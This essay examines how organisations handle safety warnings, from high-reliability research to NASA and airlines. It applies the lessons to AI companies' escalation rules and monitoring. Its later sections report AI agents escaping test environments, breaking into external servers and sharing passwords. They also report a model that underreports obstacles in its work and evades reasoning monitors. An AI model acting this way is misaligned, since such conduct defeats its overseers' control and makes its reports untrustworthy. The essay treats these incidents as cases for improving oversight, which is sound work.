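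Similar evidence exists outside hospitals. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

The simple stopping rule therefore leaves out some of the harm that false alarms do. An unnecessary pause delays the work, and it may also make people slower to respond to the next warning. That raises C and, with it, the threshold. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) presents a framework for choosing warning thresholds, with examples of monitoring that succeeded and failed.

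This objection is strongest for automated monitors. An AI company that monitors millions of actions by its agents could easily exhaust the people on call with alerts. The objection is much weaker for a considered warning from staff, because such warnings are rarer. Thiokol's engineers did not raise alarms constantly, and a dozen employees do not meet to discuss every violent message on ChatGPT. But managers who are tired of automatic alerts may also dismiss a colleague's warning, even though people have already judged it worth raising.

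Alarm fatigue does not justify demanding proof of harm either. A company can instead improve its monitors or make the first response to an alarm quicker. A ten-minute check is worthwhile even on very little evidence, and if it finds something, the case for a longer pause becomes stronger.

### A record of every warning

A company could find out whether its managers refuse too many warnings by recording all of them, including those that came to nothing. Studying only the warnings that came before disasters would repeat the mistake, made before the Challenger launch, of charting only the flights with damaged O-rings.

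Each entry would give the date, the concern and the evidence for it. Both the person raising the concern and the manager would write down how likely they thought the harm was, how bad it would be and what the organisation would lose by pausing. They would have to do this before anyone knew the outcome, so that hindsight could not change their estimates. Later, somebody without a stake in the decision would record what happened.

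Suppose that the log contains 300 refused warnings about losses 50 times as bad as a pause, so that pausing is worthwhile if the harm follows more than 2 per cent of warnings. If the harm followed in nine cases, the rate is 3 per cent, and pausing every time would have been less harmful than refusing every time. If it followed in none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent, and the refusals look reasonable. With fewer than about 150 refused warnings, a rate of 2 per cent could not be ruled out even if the harm never followed.

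Warnings that managers accepted are harder to assess, because the pause that followed may have prevented the harm that would have proved it necessary. The organisation would have to use the pause to investigate whether the warning was right. NASA, for example, could have postponed the launch and tested a joint at 31°F. For threats by ChatGPT users, the record would need to show how many accounts reviewers considered referring to the police, how many they referred, and what the police found. It would also need to show what happened to the users whom OpenAI did not refer. OpenAI could not easily find that out without intruding on their privacy, which it gave as a reason for not calling the police.

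## High-reliability organisations: what they do differently, and whether AI companies can copy it

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work but seldom had serious accidents. Most research on ignored warnings starts with an accident instead. They chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, America's air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names the company's electricity grid as the subject, while *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's later history of the project, names its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

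### Authority on a carrier's flight deck

An aircraft carrier lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs. Its crew is young, almost all of them leave within about 40 months, and half the officers change every year. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found that people worked almost as equals during flight operations, because events on deck moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior.

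Even the lowest-ranked sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck must suspend flight operations at once if he sees a danger. Officers may review or criticise his judgement later, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. The rule addresses several causes of escalation failure. The sailor has less to fear from a false alarm, he cannot leave the matter to someone senior, and he does not have to prove the danger is real before operations stop.

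In Roberts's account, decisions pass to people with the relevant expertise during emergencies and busy periods, whatever their rank, and return to the chain of command in routine work. Managers watch others' decisions and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

The crew also check each other constantly. Four engines control the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and sailors must set each engine for that aircraft's weight. If they set it too high, the cable can tear the hook off the aircraft, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people listen while the crew repeat the settings over the ship's communication lines. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but they react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had logged 250,000 landings, or about a million settings,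 without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error.

The Navy was less good at admitting that a whole ship was unready. To save money, it cut two weeks from one carrier's training period, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. They called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit until very late that it was not ready. A sailor had the authority to stop a landing, but not to change the training schedule.

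### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

*Managing the Unexpected* (2001) turned this work into advice for managers. It was written by Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who studies organisations. Its five principles address most of the problems described so far.

| Principle | What people do | Escalation problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
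| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors and near misses as information about the whole system | Normalisation of deviance |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for other explanations before applying a familiar label | Warnings that staff put in the wrong category |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep leaders in touch with what people doing the work can see | Information lost on the way up |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise containing errors that get past the safeguards | Slow action after a decision to stop |
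| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank | Managers who overrule specialists |

The last principle, deferring to expertise, is harder to follow than it looks. Columbia's managers deferred to someone they regarded as a heat-shield expert, but he was not an expert on the part of the wing that mattered most. An organisation has to know who understands a problem before it can defer to them, and with a new kind of problem it may not know.

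None of the five deals directly with diffusion of responsibility, since a team of alert people can still assume that someone else has made the decision. Kroll and colleagues do address it, reading the research as showing that high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made an early case for applying this research to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They cited high-reliability organisations as evidence that good organisation can keep a dangerous technology safe, and recommended measures such as staged releases, internal audits and a chief risk officer. The argument for copying these organisations needs three premises:

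1. Their practices cause their reliability.
2. The practices also work in other kinds of organisation.
3. AI companies can meet the conditions on which the practices depend.

### Whether the practices cause the reliability

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, so it is hard to tell whether those records came from the organisations' practices or from luck. Suppose 100 companies each run a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident every year. After 20 years, about 67 will have clean records by chance (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a researcher who visited only those 67 would find many shared habits. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still selects its cases this way.

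Luck is a poor explanation for the flight deck's record, though, because sailors repeat the same task so often. With no aircraft lost in a million settings, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about three in a million per setting. The crews were reliable at this task, but their culture may not be the reason.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, suggest several other causes of these organisations' reliability. La Porte himself had described them as knowing almost everything technical about their work and using stable, well-understood processes. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. An organisation with those advantages might be reliable even under ordinary managers.

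They also object to equating reliability with safety. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed, its parts had all worked as specified. The landing legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and the software, as designed, treated this as a touchdown and shut the engines down too early. A team in which everyone does their own job perfectly can have the same kind of accident.

A US Navy accident suggests that the culture matters but can disappear quickly. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship, the Ehime Maru, killing nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) reports that a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander's actions, although their jobs required it. It concludes that the submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours. One accident cannot show how often a better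 culture prevents others, but this one shows that a crew with rules and training can still fail to speak up.

The sharpest challenge to the Berkeley school's optimism came from the political scientist Scott Sagan. His study of America's nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared that optimism with Charles Perrow's view that some accidents are unavoidable. *A limit to safety* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes a summary of the optimistic position: "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies", if people design and manage the organisation well. Nuclear weapons were a hard test of Perrow's view because the armed forces had strong reasons to prevent an accident and plenty of money to spend on preventing one.

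Sagan devoted a chapter to the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, in January 1968. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs, and its crew was watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, they could tell commanders whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost both the radar and its backup, and the signs would have resembled a Soviet attack, so the backup had created a new way for a war to start by mistake.

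In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, Sagan gives three reasons why high-reliability organisations can't be as safe as they seem. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, a failure in one tightly linked system quickly brings down others, and people's own interests limit what they learn from accidents. He also found previously unknown near-accidents. This matters for escalation because an organisation can have a clean public record and still have failed to report how close it came to disaster.

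Perrow welcomed Sagan's book, writing that it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". His 1994 review took up Sagan's point that leaders who know how to make their work safer may still have other priorities, so more knowledge alone would not help. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had credited the Berkeley group with a more optimistic theory than it had proposed.

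Perrow's theory has problems too. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that it applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that adding interests and power to it replaces the theory rather than extending it. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the riskiest technologies, although both have had fewer accidents than mining, which he rated as simpler. In their view, Sagan's near-accidents can support either side, because a pessimist can attribute each one to luck and an optimist to safeguards that worked.

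The practices of high-reliability organisations probably make them more reliable, but nobody has separated this effect from that of stable technology and careful engineering. An AI company that copied only the practices might gain much less reliability from them than the Navy does.

### What happened when hospitals copied them

Hospitals have borrowed heavily from aviation and high-reliability research, and have measured the results. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, Stephen Muething and colleagues (2012) introduced error-prevention training and other measures based on high-reliability organisations. Serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement.

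In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) gave intensive-care staff a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and had them stop any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Infections across 103 units fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. England then introduced a similar programme in stages across nearly 200 adult units. Infections fell there too, from 3.7 to about 1.5, but Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell over the same period. Much of the English improvement would therefore probably have happened without the programme.

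Studies of team training, which teaches staff to brief each other and challenge unsafe decisions, have also had mixed results. In the American veterans' health system, Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent at the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent at the others. But the hospitals were not trained in random order, so the training may not explain the difference. When Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 15 hospitals to train their maternity staff or to wait, they found no difference in how often mothers and babies came to harm.

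*Safety III*, a paper critical of high-reliability practices, notes that efforts since 1999 have reduced preventable harm in health care only modestly outside a few targeted areas. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, David Bates of Harvard cited a study in which one in four hospital patients suffered harm during their stay. These findings suggest that a large and motivated industry can spend decades trying to copy aviation without matching its results. They don't show that the practices fail, because many hospitals may never have adopted them properly.

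The best results come from narrow tasks such as inserting a catheter, where staff already know the safe method and only have to follow it every time. Testing an AI model involves some tasks like that, but deciding whether its behaviour is dangerous is not one of them.

### How AI development differs from a flight deck

Aircraft carrier crews perform operations that the US Navy has been refining for generations. According to Leveson and colleagues, carrier aviation changed in major ways only a few times in nearly 75 years, most of all after jets arrived. AI companies release new models several times a year, and each may behave in ways its predecessors did not. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy to need several training cycles, of two or three years each, before it could approach Western standards on its first large carrier, and to lose lives while learning.

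The American navy also learned from its mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues call its written procedures a book of historical errors. Those errors include a fire on the carrier Forrestal in 1967 that killed 134 men. An AI company can learn from small failures, such as an agent that escapes and does little damage, but it cannot plan to learn from a catastrophe.

It is also less clear in AI who has the relevant expertise. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck knows what it could do to a jet engine. When OpenAI's on-call staff found agents leaving each other messages in June 2026, it was not obvious whether a security engineer or a specialist in model behaviour understood the danger better. Leveson and colleagues add that front-line workers sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring procedures but have also frequently caused them that way, and that the two cases can be told apart only in hindsight.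 In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) even say that following some high-reliability advice could lead to accidents.

The sailor's right to stop a landing avoids this difficulty because he can use it only to make things safer. An aircraft that breaks off a carrier landing can circle and try again, usually in empty sky. Breaking off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping most AI tests is more like breaking off a carrier landing, because it wastes computing time but the team can run the test again. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies already depend on carries risks more like those at the airport, because its users may have nothing safe to fall back on.

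Competition is the difference that AI companies can do least about on their own. The Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Leveson and colleagues note that in war, speed may matter more than the safety of the aircraft or even the ship. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, and its executives face that pressure routinely.

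Leaders can also say that safety comes first while showing staff the opposite. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

Leveson and colleagues know of only one organisation that has clearly managed to put safety above everything else. It is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to stop submarines flooding, which had gone 45 years without losing a boat to hull failure. The programme covers one hazard, flooding ruins any mission, and the Navy has no competitors. Even in the Navy, schedule pressure has been dangerous. Kroll and colleagues describe the loss of the USS Scorpion, which sank after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster.

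Speed and safety may conflict less than executives assume. In a computer model of a NASA exploration programme, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to hurry development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo so much work. It also made the design much less safe. Attention to safety from the start improved both the schedule and the budget. These results surprised the managers. But this was a simulation of a government programme, and an AI company racing to release a model first might value even a small gain in speed.

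These differences affect some parts of an AI company more than others. Staff keep agents inside their test environments, cancel stolen passwords and answer alerts many times under a single management, and they can rehearse these tasks. Aircraft carriers' practices could plausibly help there. Judging whether a new model is safe to release has little in common with a task repeated as often as landing aircraft on a carrier.

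High staff turnover need not stop an AI company from trying to copy these organisations. The Navy's aircraft carriers stayed reliable despite constantly losing people, and Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and everyone was always teaching someone. But the Navy also had long-serving petty officers who carried their knowledge from ship to ship, and a young company would need an equivalent.

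### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues (July 2026) also want AI companies to learn from high-reliability organisations, but their concerns differ from those of Hendrycks and his co-authors. They reject talk of AI itself causing an apocalypse and want developers to concentrate on harms from systems in use. They recommend that companies investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, value maintenance as well as new inventions, and look for weaknesses in the system before blaming a person.

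The sociologist Susan Silbey warns that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. If a company adds a safety practice but leaves these unchanged, staff may perform the practice without reducing any risk.

Silicon Valley Bank looked for its own weaknesses, as the high-reliability principle of "preoccupation with failure" requires. Its risk staff tested the bank's finances and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

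A company might appoint an official critic to question every release, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when colleagues know that the disagreement is part of a procedure. The critic also needs independence, access to information and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues describe the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. This lets people mention doubts without seeming disloyal, but it works only where the wider culture supports it.

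Letting staff object is not enough to stop a launch. Challenger's engineers were free to argue the night before the launch and did so for hours, but it went ahead. Kroll and colleagues think an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat a particular kind of concern as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time.

Large technology companies already make such agreements about keeping their websites running. Google's engineers developed site reliability engineering, in which a team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept. If a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the team can hold back new features until it is stable again. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can then point to a number that managers have already accepted.

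The discipline's main textbook claims that the error budget removes politics from these arguments. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders decide how much failure to allow. Leaders can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires them to hold a formal review afterwards.

Many large platforms are very dependable despite constant change, which is the best evidence that software companies can adopt something like high-reliability practice, but it is weaker evidence about AI safety. Website failures are frequent enough to count. A company could similarly count how often agents leave their test environments, but it cannot set a monthly allowance for catastrophes. A website outage also costs the owner money directly, so the owner has a reason to prevent it. Where safety conflicts with a company's own interests, Kroll and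 colleagues expect that the commitment will have to come from outside, for example from regulation.

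## Escalation rules and the authority to stop work

A company can write rules about who may stop a test, how long an alert may go unanswered and who must respond to an objection, even though it cannot order its staff to have a safety culture. Other industries have used such rules for decades, with mixed results. Most of the rules follow one of five designs.

| Design | How it works | Failure it should prevent |
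|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Anyone who sees a danger may halt the work without asking | A warning waits for a senior person while the danger grows |
| Default pause | Work stops unless someone shows within a set time that it is safe | Nobody answers an alert, or managers demand proof of danger |
| Named decision-maker | One person, with a deputy, has to decide | Each witness leaves the matter to another |
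| Second reporting line | Safety staff answer to someone who does not run the project | A project manager filters out bad news |
| Written reply to dissent | A manager must answer a formal objection with reasons | Staff stop reporting because they never hear back |

The first three rules suit an alert that needs an answer within minutes. The last two suit a disagreement that can run for weeks, such as whether a model is fit for release. An agent that has got onto the internet can keep acting while a manager writes a reply, so a company needs both kinds of rule.

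### Stop authority on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had told workers that anyone could stop a job that seemed unsafe. Nobody used that authority to stop the crew from continuing after a crucial safety test gave a bad result.

The test was meant to check whether cement had sealed the well. The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe. It would have stayed at zero if the seal were good, but it rose again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the disaster, a member of the rig's crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", an explanation that experts later rejected. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, where nothing flowed, and BP's representatives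 on the rig accepted that as a pass even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds.

These men had the authority to stop work but had persuaded themselves that they had no reason to. They also had no agreed way to judge the result, because neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test.

Fear may have played a part too. A survey of the crew a few weeks earlier had found the rig fairly strong on safety management, but 46 per cent of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey can't show whether fear kept anyone quiet on the night.

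A precise rule for when to stop does not ensure that people will stop. Airlines class a landing approach as unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or above the correct descent path when it reaches a set height. They generally require pilots to break off such an approach, and many promise not to punish them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation found in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that pilots broke off only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others ended in safe landings, which probably led pilots to believe that the limits were stricter than necessary.

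The industry knows the figure because flight recorders capture every approach, whether or not a pilot reports it. An AI company could keep a similar record by counting the alerts that met its criteria for a pause and how many of them were followed by one.

### How airlines taught crews to challenge the captain

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other two men in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The accident helped persuade airlines to introduce crew resource management, training that teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them.

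Many airlines also adopted a "two-challenge rule". If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges, the other pilot assumes that he is incapacitated and takes control. The junior pilot therefore does not need to persuade an unresponsive captain first. But the rule does not help when the captain answers promptly and is wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff answered the alert of 27 June and advised that the test could continue, so a rule about unanswered alerts would not have stopped the test.

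The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. The review covered only accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happened on flights that landed safely.

The evidence that the training works is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 accounts of such programmes. Trainees generally liked the training, and it tended to improve their knowledge and their behaviour in simulators, but the review could not establish its effect on safety. Accidents are too rare for most airlines to detect a difference.

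### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators told NASA to set up an independent technical authority. It would control the technical requirements, decide on every request to waive them, and have no responsibility for schedules or budgets. NASA eventually gave this authority to engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding does not come from the projects they check.

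NASA also wrote a procedure for individual dissent. An employee can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. The deciding manager must answer the dissenter in writing, and an appeal can go as far as NASA's head. The joint paper guards well against the loss of detail that occurred with Columbia, because the dissenter approves the wording that senior managers will read.

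The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, before the space shuttle Discovery's second flight since the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. Scolese and O'Connor hadn't tried to block the launch, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

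The safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, but he knew who disagreed and why, and he accepted the risk publicly under his own name. The managers of Columbia's flight in 2003 had no such account of the engineers' doubts when they made their decision. A dissent procedure can ensure that the person in charge understands the objections before deciding, but that person may still choose to take the risk.

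The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure, called a differing professional opinion. A panel of three reviews the employee's case, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee may appeal.

Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut until its owner had shown that it could withstand newly studied earthquake faults. The agency rejected his case in May 2014 and his appeal that September, about 14 months after he filed. His dissent did not shut the reactors in the meantime. His file number, DPO-2013-002, shows that his was the second case that year, which suggests that staff rarely use the procedure. This may be because most disagreements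 end earlier and informally, or because staff find the formal route too slow or too risky.

### OpenAI's escalation plan

In the technical report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out a protocol for misbehaviour by its models. It was adding to an existing response plan for safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers the detection, investigation and external reporting of critical incidents. The new protocol combines several of the five designs:

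1. Triggers: OpenAI lists behaviours that staff must escalate and assigns a response to each level of severity.
2. Notice: when automated monitoring finds something worrying, the system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do so within 30 minutes.
3. Paging: for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff day or night. Whoever answers may end the experiment.
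4. Pause: if the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. Silence: OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.
6. Decision rights: OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and restoring service.

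The fourth step shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test, but under the new rule they would need conclusive evidence to let it continue. The rule still depends on people following an instruction ("expected to pause"), and the airlines' experience with unstable approaches shows how easily people can ignore one.

The two time limits can add up to an hour. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its internal settings. They posted its passwords to their message board 26 minutes later and first ran their own commands on the server at 16:07. If monitoring had detected the attack only at 04:38, a pause an hour later would have been too late to stop the agents sharing the passwords, but it would have come more than ten hours before they ran the commands.

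The sixth step, a promise to clarify decision rights, was the least finished. It does not yet specify whose approval a responder needs at 3 a.m., but it does cover restarting work, which mattered in July, when the tests resumed two days after responders had found the compromise.

Around the same time, OpenAI was reorganising the staff who would carry out such plans. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that the company dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, but this source is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and therefore weak evidence. Spreading the work could put safety staff closer to the projects they monitor, or leave nobody with an overview of all of them.

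### The disclosure rule and the November update

On 16 September OpenAI added a rule for publicly disclosing misalignment incidents. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents didn't fit neatly into either category. Fried and Sabin report that under the new rule any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within 6 business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Staff who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

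These targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates for the six incidents published that day. The most recently discovered was published after 27 business days, and those found in May after about 80. If the target period starts only once reviewers have assigned a track, a case can sit unreviewed for months without breaching the target.

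Flagging a case through this route also does not give an employee the right to stop the model. It starts a review for publication, and the model may keep running while colleagues discuss which track the case belongs on. OpenAI's older channels for staff have a similar limit. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) lists managers, human resources, lawyers and a 24-hour anonymous line as contacts. These suit a complaint about misconduct better than a strange log entry that someone needs to understand the same night.

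The update of 18 November moved some decisions from people to software. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the update in 日本時事新聞. The August plan left the pause to staff, who could hesitate or argue, but they no longer have to make that decision when a model reaches the internet.

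An automatic stop works best where the boundary is clear. OpenAI explained in the same update that once employees start using a model internally, they can give it access to the web, company chat and code. Reaching the internet is then normal, so the company relies more on the model's alignment and on monitors to assess what it does there.

### How the rules have fared since August

The first test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a weakness in how OpenAI had configured DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In June, when agents had also crossed a network boundary, the company let the test continue.

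The contrast is good evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to stop, but weaker evidence about the protocol. The relevant measure for the 30-minute rule is the time from the first alert to the model stopping, which the length of the halt doesn't show. The company was also under investigation and in the news, so almost any escape that month would have got executives' attention. A similar incident after two quiet years would be a harder test of the protocol.

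According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said that it had paused at "a real competitive cost". It also said that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic had decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and said that the decision was independent of any safety incident. A pause scheduled in advance does not depend on an employee being brave enough to raise an alert.

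OpenAI had already acted on what staff saw in a less prominent case. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its own agents had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Withdrawing a model from colleagues is easier than halting a training run, but the case shows that a general inability to stop work did not cause the missed signals.

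The incidents that OpenAI found only by searching old records are a bigger problem for the plan, because a rule about alerts cannot help when there is no alert. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, for example, apparently went unnoticed for 54 days. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear from that figure how many of the incidents anyone noticed at the time.

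The Australian case also tests the sixth step. The August plan listed notifying affected outsiders among the decisions that needed a clear owner. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach when the company published the plan, but the email to Australia did not go out until 15 days later.

The clearest success is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release after researchers raised concerns. Their task was easier than that of the staff on call in June, because a model is not released until someone approves it and the researchers had weeks rather than minutes to make their case.

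The next release makes the success look less complete, because a decision to hold back one model does not settle what standard the next must meet. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it was less honest about what it had done. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company describing the new model as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The two faults may differ greatly in degree, and OpenAI said that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

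OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The August protocol depends on that kind of monitoring to raise the alert.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers have published less about alerts during tests. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports of breaches went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or could go to the board if they concerned that officer's conduct. Anthropic also promised to write procedures for emergencies, including a pause in training, and to rehearse them. Rehearsal is sensible because staff who have never stopped a large training run may not know how to do it quickly.

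Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the large decisions still have named decision-makers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sets "alert thresholds", which are test results that suggest a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan and submits it for approval to governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Several councils could share this role. Sharing it protects against one careless executive but may leave a researcher unsure whom to call.

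Neither the 2024 Anthropic policy nor the 2025 Google DeepMind framework has a time limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes, and both mainly cover what a model can do rather than what an agent is currently doing. On paper, OpenAI's rules for live incidents are the most specific of the three, though it wrote them after the most public failure. The other two companies may have detailed but unpublished instructions for their on-call staff.

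### Auditors and written objections

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) proposes another safeguard. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the executives who run those controls. Schuett argues that they could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

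Auditors would help escalation most by checking closed alerts. Suppose that staff closed 1,000 alerts last year and wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of them. An auditor who examines a random 50 has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If staff wrongly dismissed only 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. A small audit can therefore reveal frequent mistakes, but it will often miss rare ones.

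Audit also needs auditors who understand the work and are willing to report bad news. Few people can yet judge whether a strange model log is dangerous, and most of them work on the projects they would have to check. Banks have had internal auditors for generations, and those auditors have still sometimes failed badly. In January 2025 an American regulator fined Wells Fargo's former chief auditor $7 million for his part in a scandal in which staff opened accounts without customers' permission.

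Outside assessors could do some of the same checking. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo will see behaviour that monitors have flagged and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which could let it compare the warnings with OpenAI's responses. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

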